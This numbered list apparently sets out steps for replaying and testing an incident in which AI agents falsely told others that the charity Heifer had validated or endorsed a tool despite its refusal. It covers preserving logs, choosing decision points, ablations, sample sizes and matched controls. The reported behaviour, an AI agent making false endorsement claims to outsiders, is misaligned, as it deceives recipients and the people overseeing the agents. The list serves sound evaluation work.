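1. Preserve the whole log before anyone cleans up, including the agent's notes, the group chat, the model version and the scaffold's settings. Publishing it lets outsiders check the analysis, as with CRUX, but personal details have to come out first.
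2. Find the decision point. The obvious choice is the moment before Opus wrote the false claim, but the tester should also try an earlier one, before Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Anthropic's replays show how much a few steps can matter.
3. Rebuild the situation with an email tool that delivers nothing, then run the original model without any changes. If it hardly ever repeats the false claim, either the original email was a fluke or the copy has left out something important.
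4. Change one thing at a time. One version could keep Heifer's refusal in the notes and remove only Sonnet's claim. Telling a 60% rate of false endorsements from a 40% rate takes about 95 emails per version.
5. Add matched ordinary cases, such as notes in which a charity really has adopted the website. The agent should mention this endorsement. Without such cases, a model that never mentions any partner would get a perfect score. A hacking test likewise needs exercises in which the outside project is a permitted target.
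6. Compare the results with later real use. The Village's organisers could count the false endorsements in the drafts that agents submit for approval, before and after a fix. If the rate falls in the replays but not in the drafts, the fix works only for the Heifer case.
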